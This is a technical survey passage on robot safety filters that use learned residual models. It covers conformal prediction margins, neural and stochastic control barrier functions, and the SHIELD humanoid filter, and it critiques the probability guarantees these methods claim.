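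*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) considers two ways to bound the error over a whole run. One is a union bound, which combines the bounds for each time step by adding up their miss rates. The other is a more efficient conformal bound for the whole time series. With a union bound over 1,000 steps, 95% coverage for the run requires 99.995% coverage at each step, which takes at least 19,999 calibration runs. Scoring each run by its worst error gives the same 95% coverage with as few as 19.

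Another approach, online conformal prediction, does not require exchangeability. It raises the margin after each miss and lowers it slightly after each success. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 1 mm, a miss raises the margin by 0.9 mm and a success lowers it by 0.1 mm, so the margin can stay roughly constant only if about one prediction in ten misses. This works for any sequence of bounded errors, even if the errors depend on the margin, so the controller can change freely.

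Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, apply this rule to the error accumulated over a prediction horizon. They keep a separate threshold for each time step in the horizon, because each label becomes available only after the horizon has passed. They test the method on a simulated quadcopter whose neural network adapts in flight.

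The guarantee holds only for the long-run average. If errors can reach 10 mm and the step is 1 mm, the paper's formula allows the average miss rate to differ from its target by up to 11/K after K updates. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point takes 1,100 updates, or about 18 minutes if each threshold is updated once a second. The rule also keeps lowering the threshold until misses occur, which is a concern when one crash could destroy the robot.

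### Neural Barriers

Pan and colleagues combine a network that learns in flight with conformal margins, and claim that their method "guarantees safety at all time". In parallel, the safety filter computes a command 100 times a second, the conformal program updates the margin 10 times a second, and a new network is ready about twice a second.

The learned residual is the weighted sum of three small networks. Each training round replaces the oldest network with a new one, and older networks get smaller weights, which limits how abruptly the estimate can change. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 units each in the simulation, while the quadrotor needed 64 units per layer.

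The program computes the margin from a queue of readings that arrived after the current network finished training, and it empties the queue whenever a new network takes over. The calibration data are therefore new to the network, and all earlier data can still serve for training. A reading's weight falls by a factor ρ for each step back in the queue. The program also adds an imaginary reading with infinite error and a weight of 1 to stand for the next reading. A 90% margin is finite only if the real weights add up to at least 9, which is impossible if ρ is below 0.9. At 120 readings a second, nearly identical readings can supply this weight within about a tenth of a second.

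Weighting reduces the loss of coverage when conditions change but does not eliminate it. In the general theory of weighted conformal prediction, coverage can fall short of the target by an amount that depends on how far the data have drifted. Pan and colleagues state the full target coverage and omit this shortfall.

### From state error to residual error

A conformal score compares a prediction with the truth, but nobody measures the true residual directly. Pan and colleagues offer two solutions. One uses finite differences as labels and accepts their error. The other takes the error in the predicted state, which the robot can measure, and uses a theorem to convert it into a bound on the residual.

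Let g(t) be the learned residual minus the true one at time t, and let q be a bound on the error in the predicted state (unrelated to the q in the safety filter). The theorem assumes that g changes by at most L per second. L is the sum of two products, one for the true residual and one for the network. Each product is the rate at which the residual changes with the state times the rate at which the state changes with time.

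The proof looks at a window of one second. If the predicted state is within q of the true state at both ends of the window, the integral of g over the window is at most 2q. If g has size G at the start, its size along the same direction is still at least G − Ls after s seconds, so the integral is at least G − L/2. Therefore

G ≤ 2q + L/2

The published bound also includes q times the network's Lipschitz constant, because the network takes the measured state as input rather than the predicted one. If the state bound holds with 80% probability at each end, the residual bound holds with at least 60% probability.

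This proof does not match its use, because the window lasts one second but the scores come from predictions that restart at every reading and run for only 10 ms. Suppose the cart has a constant residual of −0.3 m/s and the network's output is zero. Nothing changes with the state, so L and the network's Lipschitz constant are both zero. After 10 ms the predicted position is off by 3 mm, so q = 0.003, and the theorem gives an error of at most 0.006 m/s, when the true error is 0.3 m/s, fifty times as large.

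The proof also treats the whole difference between the predicted and true motion as the integral of g. But the nominal model takes the predicted state as its input, so its output differs from what it would be at the true state. This doesn't matter for the cart, whose nominal speed depends only on the command, but for a drone, an error in the predicted speed also causes an error in the predicted position.

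### The length of the window

The argument works for a window of any length T. The following version is not in the paper by Pan and colleagues. The integral of g over the window is at least GT − LT²/2 and at most 2q, so

G ≤ 2q/T + LT/2

Their bound is the case T = 1 second. A short window magnifies the error in the state, because the same few millimetres have less time to build up. A long window lets the residual change more. As the cart starts to brake, its residual changes by about 0.5 m/s every second. If predictions stay within 2 mm of the measured position, the bound depends on T as follows:

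| Window T | 2q/T (m/s) | LT/2 (m/s) | Bound on the error (m/s) | Limit on the cart, ε/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.400 | 0.003 | 0.403 | 20 cm |
| 0.05 s | 0.080 | 0.013 | 0.093 | 4.6 cm |
| 0.13 s | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.063 | 3.2 cm |
| 0.3 s | 0.013 | 0.075 | 0.088 | 4.4 cm |
| 1 s | 0.004 | 0.250 | 0.254 | 13 cm |

For a fixed q, the bound is smallest at a window of T = 2√(q/L), where it equals 2√(qL). In practice q grows with T, because a wrong model's predictions drift further from the truth over a longer window. The calibration scores therefore have to come from predictions over the same window as the bound.

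Cherenson and Panagou had already derived almost the same formula. Their score is the largest accumulated error over any part of the horizon, so it bounds the integral directly, and their formula has q where this paper's has 2q. They use q/T + LT/2 when the horizon is short and √(2Lq) when it is long enough to contain the window that gives the tightest bound. They also need to know L in advance.

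### A 60% target

In simulation, Pan and colleagues had a point-like robot follow a path that ran through or close to obstacles, while an unknown force pulled it toward them, pushed it away, or alternated between the two. They set the coverage target at 60% because higher targets made the robot too cautious at the start. The margins from the network that learned in flight covered the true residual 57% to 67% of the time, depending on the force and the number of obstacles. In ten trials of each case, the robot never entered an obstacle.

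The robot therefore stayed safe the whole time, although its error margin was too small about 40% of the time. The coverage guarantee cannot explain this, because if readings were independent, a margin that holds 60% of the time would have less than a 1 in 10²² chance of holding for one full second. The robot probably stayed safe because the filter is conservative in other ways. It applies the largest error over all the equations of motion to each of them, then assumes the worst combination. Many errors that exceed the margin are also harmless, because they point away from the obstacle or the robot is far from it.

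The theorem-based margin was much more conservative than the one from finite differences. When the force pulled the robot toward a single obstacle, the robot kept an average distance of 1.10 m with the theorem-based margin and 0.16 m with finite differences. When the force alternated, the theorem-based margin kept the robot 2.62 m away, farther than the worst-case filter's 1.59 m. The Lipschitz term dominates the margin, which may be why the mismatch in the window did not lead to a collision.

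### The wind test

In the fans' 7.6 m/s wind, the 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure eight and had to stay 1 m from the centres of two obstacles. The coverage target was 90%, and the margin came from finite differences, so the flights did not test the theorem. Each filter flew five times. The table converts the published values of h into distances, assuming that h is the squared distance minus the squared limit, as in the simulation:

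| Filter | Lowest h, average of five flights | Depth inside the forbidden zone | Share of time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case filter | 0.02 | None | 0.06% |
| Adaptive filter, one unknown constant per axis | −0.14 | 7 cm | 53% |
| Network learning in flight, start after 4 s of data | −0.23 | 12 cm | 1.43% |
| Network learning in flight, start after 20 s of data | −0.01 | 0.5 cm | 0.38% |
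| Network trained beforehand, one round | −0.03 | 1.5 cm | 0.41% |
| Network trained beforehand, two rounds | −0.05 | 2.5 cm | 1.38% |

The quadrotor left the safe set with all four versions that use a network. This contradicts the claim of safety at all times, but is consistent with 90% coverage per instant, which would allow the margin to be too small for 15 seconds of a 150-second flight. The quadrotor was inside the forbidden zone for 0.6 to 2.1 seconds. The methods with a network were still far safer than the adaptive filters, and let the quadrotor fly closer to the obstacles than the worst-case filter did.

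The calibration queue may explain some of the violations. It holds about one second of data, so when the quadrotor flies from calm air into the wind, the margin still reflects the calm air for a moment.

The second round of training before the flight brought the quadrotor another 2 cm closer to the obstacles on average and more than tripled its time inside the zone. A better network makes smaller errors, so the margin shrinks and the robot flies nearer to the edge, where each miss matters more. Fixing the coverage at each instant does not prevent this.

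The five flights could support a bound on the lowest h over a whole flight. If a sixth flight with the same filter and wind is exchangeable with them, its lowest h stays above the lowest of the five with probability 5/6 (83%). Pan and colleagues publish only the average of the five.

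## Learning the spread of the error instead of its value

The networks on the Segway and AMBER-3M output one estimate of the error for each state, but sometimes no single value is right because the same state and command can lead to different outcomes. Suppose the cart's model is exact except for a bucket that hangs from the cart and swings once a second, adding between −0.3 and +0.3 m/s to the cart's velocity. The log records the cart's position and command but nothing about the bucket, so the labels at any position are spread across that range. However much data the engineers collect, the best single prediction is zero, and a filter that uses this prediction lets the cart swing up to 4.5 cm past the wall.

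Walking has a similar effect. The body speeds up and slows down within every step, but a model whose state contains only the body's position and the commanded velocity leaves out which foot is in the air, so the disturbance looks random. Engineers can add the missing quantity to the state if they can measure it. Otherwise, they can train a network to predict both the average and the spread of the residual at each state.

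### A barrier condition that holds on average

Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, did this for a quadrotor, with a controller they call Online Risk-Informed Optimization (ORIO). They describe the motion in discrete steps:

x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k) + d_k

F is the nominal model's prediction of the next state, and d_k is the error that builds up during step k. The barrier condition in discrete time is h(x_{k+1}) ≥ αh(x_k), where α is a number between 0 and 1 rather than the decay function. For a linear decay function γh and a time step Δt, α = 1 − γΔt, so the cart's decay function 2h gives α = 0.99 with steps of 5 ms.

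If d_k is random and has no upper limit, no command satisfies this condition for every possible outcome. ORIO therefore requires it only on average:

E[h(x_{k+1}) | x_k] ≥ αh(x_k)

The average of h is hard to compute when h is curved. For a concave h (one that curves downward) whose curvature is at most λ, it is enough that

h(F(x, u) + μ(x)) − (λ/2)·tr Σ(x) ≥ αh(x)

where μ is the mean of the residual and tr Σ is the sum of its variances.

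The spread therefore makes the filter more cautious only if h is curved. For the cart, h = 1 − x is linear, so ORIO would handle the swinging bucket exactly as a filter that predicts a single error of zero would. The function h = 1 − x² describes the same wall, but with α = 0.99 and a standard deviation of 5 cm per step, the cart would stop 13 cm short of it.

ORIO gets μ and Σ from a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a network that generates samples of the residual. Its decoder takes the state and a few random numbers z, and outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution. Different values of z give different distributions, so z can stand for whatever the state leaves out, such as the position of the bucket. During training, an encoder takes the state and the measured residual, and outputs values of z that could explain them. Training raises the probability that the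 decoder gives to the measured residual, and keeps the encoder's z close to the output of a third network that receives only the state. The third network is needed in flight, when the residual hasn't been measured yet. The drone's computer draws 200 values of z, 100 times a second. It averages the 200 means to get μ, and adds the spread of those means to the average covariance to get Σ.

### When the spread matters

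In the first hardware test, Cosner and colleagues dropped the drone from about 2 m, at least 50 times for each filter. With the uncorrected filter, the drone violated the constraint almost at once. An ordinary network that outputs a single value, trained on about two minutes of flight data, kept the drone safe and behaved almost exactly like the CVAE. They conclude that plain regression, as used on the Segway, is enough when the disturbance varies little at a given state.

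In the second test, the drone carried a 0.55 kg load on a cable, which at times swung out to nearly 90 degrees. The state did not include the load. The system broke the safety constraint with the ordinary network but not with ORIO. The published curves average 14 flights. If all 14 succeeded, that would rule out success rates below about 81% at the 95% confidence level.

The test with the load doesn't show that ORIO did better because it learned the spread. ORIO subtracts a margin and the ordinary network does not, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary network that subtracts a fixed margin. Cosner and colleagues included a filter with a constant mean and covariance in the drop test, but not in this one.

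ORIO also comes with a bound on the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within K steps:

P ≤ 1 − (h₀/M)·α^K

where h₀ is the starting value of h and M is the largest value h can take. The simulated flights lasted two seconds at 333 steps a second, with α = 0.9975. Even for a drone that starts at the safest possible state, the bound allows an exit with a probability of 81%. Cosner and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose.

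The bound does not strictly cover the swinging load either, because it assumes that the distribution of d_k depends only on the current state. A load that pulls the drone down now will probably still pull it down 10 ms later. On the cart, the bucket's push over half a swing adds up to 9.5 cm, while 50 independent pushes of the same typical size would add up to about 1.5 cm.

### A filter above a walking policy

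*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that is 1.32 m tall, weighs about 40 kg and has 23 motorised joints. A walking policy, a network trained by reinforcement learning, turns a commanded velocity (forward, sideways and turning) into joint positions. The safety filter changes only the velocity command, so it works without retraining the policy or having access to its internals.

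The filter's nominal model is a single integrator, like the cart's, but for position and heading:

new pose = old pose + Δt·(commanded velocity + d)

The term d includes every difference between the command and what the legs do. Yang and colleagues recorded about six minutes of walking without obstacles for each of two walking controllers, the manufacturer's and their own, and trained a CVAE on each recording. Each CVAE takes the last four poses and commands as input, which can reveal delays and the robot's actual speed. On the cart, a short history would show which way the bucket is pushing. They write that the history greatly improves accuracy, but they publish no comparison without it.

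The computer uses the CVAE's output twice. First it subtracts the mean of d from the user's command, so a robot that drifts left at 0.1 m/s has 0.1 m/s to the right added to its command. The filter then finds the nearest command that satisfies the average barrier condition, which includes the mean and covariance of d. The filter runs 100 times a second, but the mean and covariance are updated only about every 1.2 seconds. The correction can therefore remove a steady drift but cannot follow the error from a single footfall.

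The CVAE's input is the command before filtering, which avoids solving for the command and the residual together. But when the filter slows the robot, the prediction still describes the faster command. Suppose the cart has a weak motor and a floor that slopes toward the wall (ẋ = 0.8u + 0.1), and the user asks for 1 m/s. At that command the cart moves 0.1 m/s slower than commanded, so the filter adds 0.1 m/s to its speed limit. Close to the wall, the filtered command is small and the cart moves faster than commanded. It stops 11 cm past the wall, compared with 6 cm without learning.

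The published pseudocode also differs from the formula in the text, because its safety constraint leaves out the mean of d. If the robot ran the pseudocode, the mean would change only the command that enters the filter. On the cart with one command, the correction would then have no effect wherever the filter intervenes.

### Indoors, outdoors and in simulation

In the indoor tests, a planner chose a path around fixed obstacles. The filter treated each obstacle as a cylinder with a radius of 0.3 m and added 0.38 m for the robot's body. Success meant walking past without contact, which is easier than staying in the safe set. Without a filter, tracking errors kept the robot from avoiding the obstacle completely. With an ordinary discrete-time filter, it either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With SHIELD, the robot got past single and multiple obstacles. Outdoors,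 a user with a joystick steered the robot straight at people, or left it standing while people walked up to it, and the filter moved it out of the way.

Yang and colleagues report no trial counts, success rates or distances for these hardware tests. Velocity tracking improved noticeably in their plots, but they do not quantify the improvement.

In simulation, a point robot moved at 0.5 m/s through randomly placed obstacles in 100 trials of 2,000 steps each. When Yang and colleagues allowed more risk, the robot travelled further and violated the constraint more often, but the measured violation rate always stayed well below the target. However, that rate is the share of all time steps with h below zero, while the target is the probability of leaving the safe set at any point within ten steps. If every run spent 20 of its 2,000 steps too close to an obstacle, the measured rate would be only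 1%.

### The exit-probability bound

SHIELD's guarantee comes from a theorem by Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*. Call the difference between h after a step and its expected value the surprise. The theorem has three conditions:

- The average barrier condition holds at every step, given everything that has happened so far.
- The variance of the surprise is at most σ².
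- h never comes out more than J below its expected value.

Suppose h starts at h₀. Applying the average condition K times leaves at least α^K·h₀, plus the surprises, each weighted by a power of α. The robot can leave the safe set within K steps only if the weighted surprises add up to −α^K·h₀ or less at some point. Freedman's inequality, a 1975 result on sums of random terms with mean zero, limits how likely that is. With

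ℓ = α^K·h₀/J and v = Kσ²/J²

the bound is

P ≤ e^ℓ · (v/(ℓ + v))^(ℓ + v)

With h₀ = 1, α = 0.99, J = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, ten steps give ℓ = 9.04 and v = 2.5, so P ≤ e^9.04 · (2.5/11.54)^11.54, which is about 0.0002. For 100 steps, ℓ falls to 3.66 and v rises to 25, so the bound is about 0.77.

| Steps | Lowest h possible | Freedman bound | Tighter version | ORIO's bound if h can reach 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
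| 10 | −0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.55 |
| 20 | −1.0 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.59 |
| 50 | −3.3 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 100 | −6.0 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The second column shows what happens if every surprise is as bad as possible, which is how projection-to-state safety treats errors. The tighter version, from a footnote in the same paper, replaces K in v with (1 − α^(2K))/(1 − α²) because older surprises count for less. Unlike ORIO's bound, both versions work when h has no upper limit, for example when h is the distance to an obstacle.

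If each step is a footfall, three per second as in the paper's walking simulation, the example corresponds to a robot 1 m from an obstacle, with the robot's position varying by about 5 cm after each footfall. The bound is strong for about three seconds but gives little assurance after half a minute. It is also loose by then. If the surprises are as often positive as negative, the true probability over 100 steps is at most about 0.27.

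In SHIELD, the engineer chooses an acceptable risk P, and the computer solves the formula for α. In the example, a risk of 1% over ten steps gives α = 0.953. But at h = 0.5, the bound is 4% even with α = 1, so no permitted α meets the target. This happens wherever h is below about 0.62, which is where the filter matters most. Yang and colleagues do not say what the filter does in that case.

To cover longer walks, SHIELD recalculates α every K steps and adds up the risks. The simulation uses blocks of ten 10 ms steps, so a minute contains 600 blocks. Keeping the total risk below 10% requires a risk of less than 0.017% in each block.

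Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, require the barrier condition to hold at each step with probability at least 1 − p, rather than on average. The robot then stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − p)^H. One version of their filter finds a command that satisfies the condition for each of 113 sampled disturbances, which gives p = 0.1 with 99% confidence at each step. Over 20 steps, this guarantees only that the robot has at least a 12% chance of staying safe, with 80% confidence. In simulation, the robot stayed safe much more often.

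They also report that a filter based on averages did not meet this guarantee. That filter used α = 0.01, which lets the expected h drop to a hundredth of its value in one step. With this α, ORIO's bound is close to 1 after 20 steps, so the result doesn't contradict the theory of averages. On a real four-legged robot crossing a slippery, sloping ramp, another version of their method, using 5,000 recorded steps, succeeded in four of five runs. The unfiltered controller and an ordinary filter consistently left the safe set.

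### What a held-out test can check

The theorem's guarantee applies if its three conditions hold. But SHIELD takes the mean from a learned distribution, the variance from training data and the step bound from measured footsteps, and any of these can be wrong on a new walk.

An error in the mean adds up over time. If the network overestimates the expected h by 0.01 per step, the proof can account for this by subtracting the accumulated shortfall from α^K·h₀. Over ten steps, the bound rises from 0.0002 to 0.0008. Over 100 steps, the shortfall is 0.63, which exceeds the α^K·h₀ of 0.37, so the proof gives no bound. Held-out runs can detect such an error, since the average of 100 independent surprises with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.005. The engineers have to compute this average separately for different speeds and distances, because an error near obstacles can cancel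 one elsewhere.

The variance is also easy to check, at least under the test conditions, where a hundred held-out steps give σ to within about 7%. SHIELD cautiously uses the largest value in its data, but σ could still be higher on wet pavement. If the true σ were 0.1 instead of 0.05, the ten-step bound would be 0.04, about 200 times higher. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames point out that the bound still holds when the distribution changes if σ and J remain valid. The average condition must also remain valid, which depends on the network's mean.

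The step bound J is the hardest to confirm. SHIELD sets it to twice the change in h between footsteps, measured on the robot. A single larger drop in a held-out test would disprove this value, but 300 footfalls without one show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 1% of footfalls exceed it. That leaves up to a 10% chance of exceeding J within ten footfalls, far more than the 0.0002 in the bound. A limit based on the robot's leg length would be more reliable but would weaken the bound. With J = 0.6, for steps of 30 cm, the ten-step bound rises to 0.03.

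Held-out data from the original recordings cannot show how the residual changes when the filter acts, because those recordings contain no obstacles and therefore none of the sudden braking and sidestepping that the filter commands. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) calls the gap between the policy's command and the executed one a recurring issue, and notes that many methods do not optimise for the change in data it causes. The episodic procedure handles this change in data by running the robot again after each refit, but SHIELD collects data only once.

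Engineers could collect the missing data safely by placing virtual obstacles in the software. The filter would react to them as if they were real, but the robot could not collide with them. These runs would provide the data needed to check the mean and the variance while the filter is acting. Moving people need separate tests, because the filter's model has no term for an obstacle's own motion. A person who walks toward the robot at 1 m/s reduces h by 33 cm with each footfall.

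Virtual obstacles also allow a direct test of the claimed probability, without checking the three conditions separately. As with conformal prediction, the runs must resemble those in deployment. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of leaving the safe set over ten footfalls is at most 1%, the robot needs 299 runs in a row without leaving it, or about 17 minutes of walking. Showing that the chance is at most 0.0002 would take about 15,000 such runs, or 14 hours.
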